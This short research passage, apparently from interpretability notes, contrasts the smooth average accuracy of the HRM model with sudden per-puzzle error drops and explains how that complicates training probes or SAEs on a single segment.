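Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining its solution step by step, and their average accuracy rises gradually. Ren and Liu found the same gradual improvement on average, but on individual puzzles the error often stayed level for many segments and then suddenly fell to zero. If 16 puzzles are each solved suddenly in a different segment, the average rises smoothly even though no puzzle improves gradually. As in looped transformers, a probe or SAE trained on a single segment would then mix examples at different stages.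 Researchers could separate these stages by aligning each puzzle's activations to the segment where its error drops.
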